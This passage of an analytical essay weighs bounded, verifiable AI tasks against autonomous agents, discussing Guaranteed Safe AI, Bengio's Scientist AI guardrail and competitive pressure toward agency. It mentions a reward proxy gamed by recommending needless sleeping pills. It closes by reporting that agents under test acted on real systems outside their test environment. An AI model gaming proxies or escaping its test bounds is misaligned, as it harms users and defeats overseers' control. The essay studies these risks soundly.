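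A measured outcome can still be only a proxy for what a user wants. An assistant rewarded for a user's hours of sleep would get full credit for recommending sleeping pills that the user doesn't need. Silver and Sutton answer that users' feedback could adjust the reward as problems appear, so that people steer the system without specifying everything beforehand. This works if the harm is visible and reversible and people notice it in time. Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts alone for long periods.

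*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition favors systems that act on their own. A system that chooses its own data, experiments and computations can learn faster than one that waits for people to choose them, and a company that lets it act saves the cost of approving each step. If so, bounded systems will lose customers even when everybody agrees that they are safer. Rate control fits this argument, since nobody could approve every QP.

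The evidence from machine-written games supports widening only in part. Eureka and Absolute Zero both relied on checks that people had chosen, and practice on self-made tasks tended to collapse when there was no reliable way to check the answers. Defenders of widening can reply that physical tests also provide a check, since whether a bridge stands doesn't depend on what its designer believed. Such tests are slower than running Python, and some can't be repeated.

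### The case for bounded and checked tasks

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that even powerful systems should still be checked. This requires a mathematical model of the world the system will affect, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification, or at least proves a bound on the probability of harm. TensorGame has simple versions of all three. The model is subtraction, the specification is that the tensor ends as all zeros, and the verifier repeats the arithmetic.

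The first two parts are the hard ones. Unlike subtraction, hospitals and economies have no exact model, and a proof doesn't cover effects that the model omits. The sorting-network run had a similar gap, since the check that a network sorts was exact but the score that ranked networks was backwards. Supporters can answer that engineers already certify aircraft and bridges with imperfect models and safety margins, and that a stated assumption is easier to criticize than a neural network. The main question is whether people can model enough of the world for the most valuable tasks, or only for those that already resemble games.

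*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting what the system is for. The proposed Scientist AI would develop theories to explain its observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain its answers are, without pursuing goals in the world. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's planned action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

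The argument from competition applies here too, since somebody will want to connect the predictor to a system that acts. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail partly answers this, because it would make the predictor useful to people who build agents anyway. The guardrail's protection depends on good estimates for situations unlike past ones, where an agent searching for high-scoring plans will often end up.

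The limits on a task also have to hold, and a test environment that people describe as closed may not be. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents under test had acted on real systems outside their test environment.
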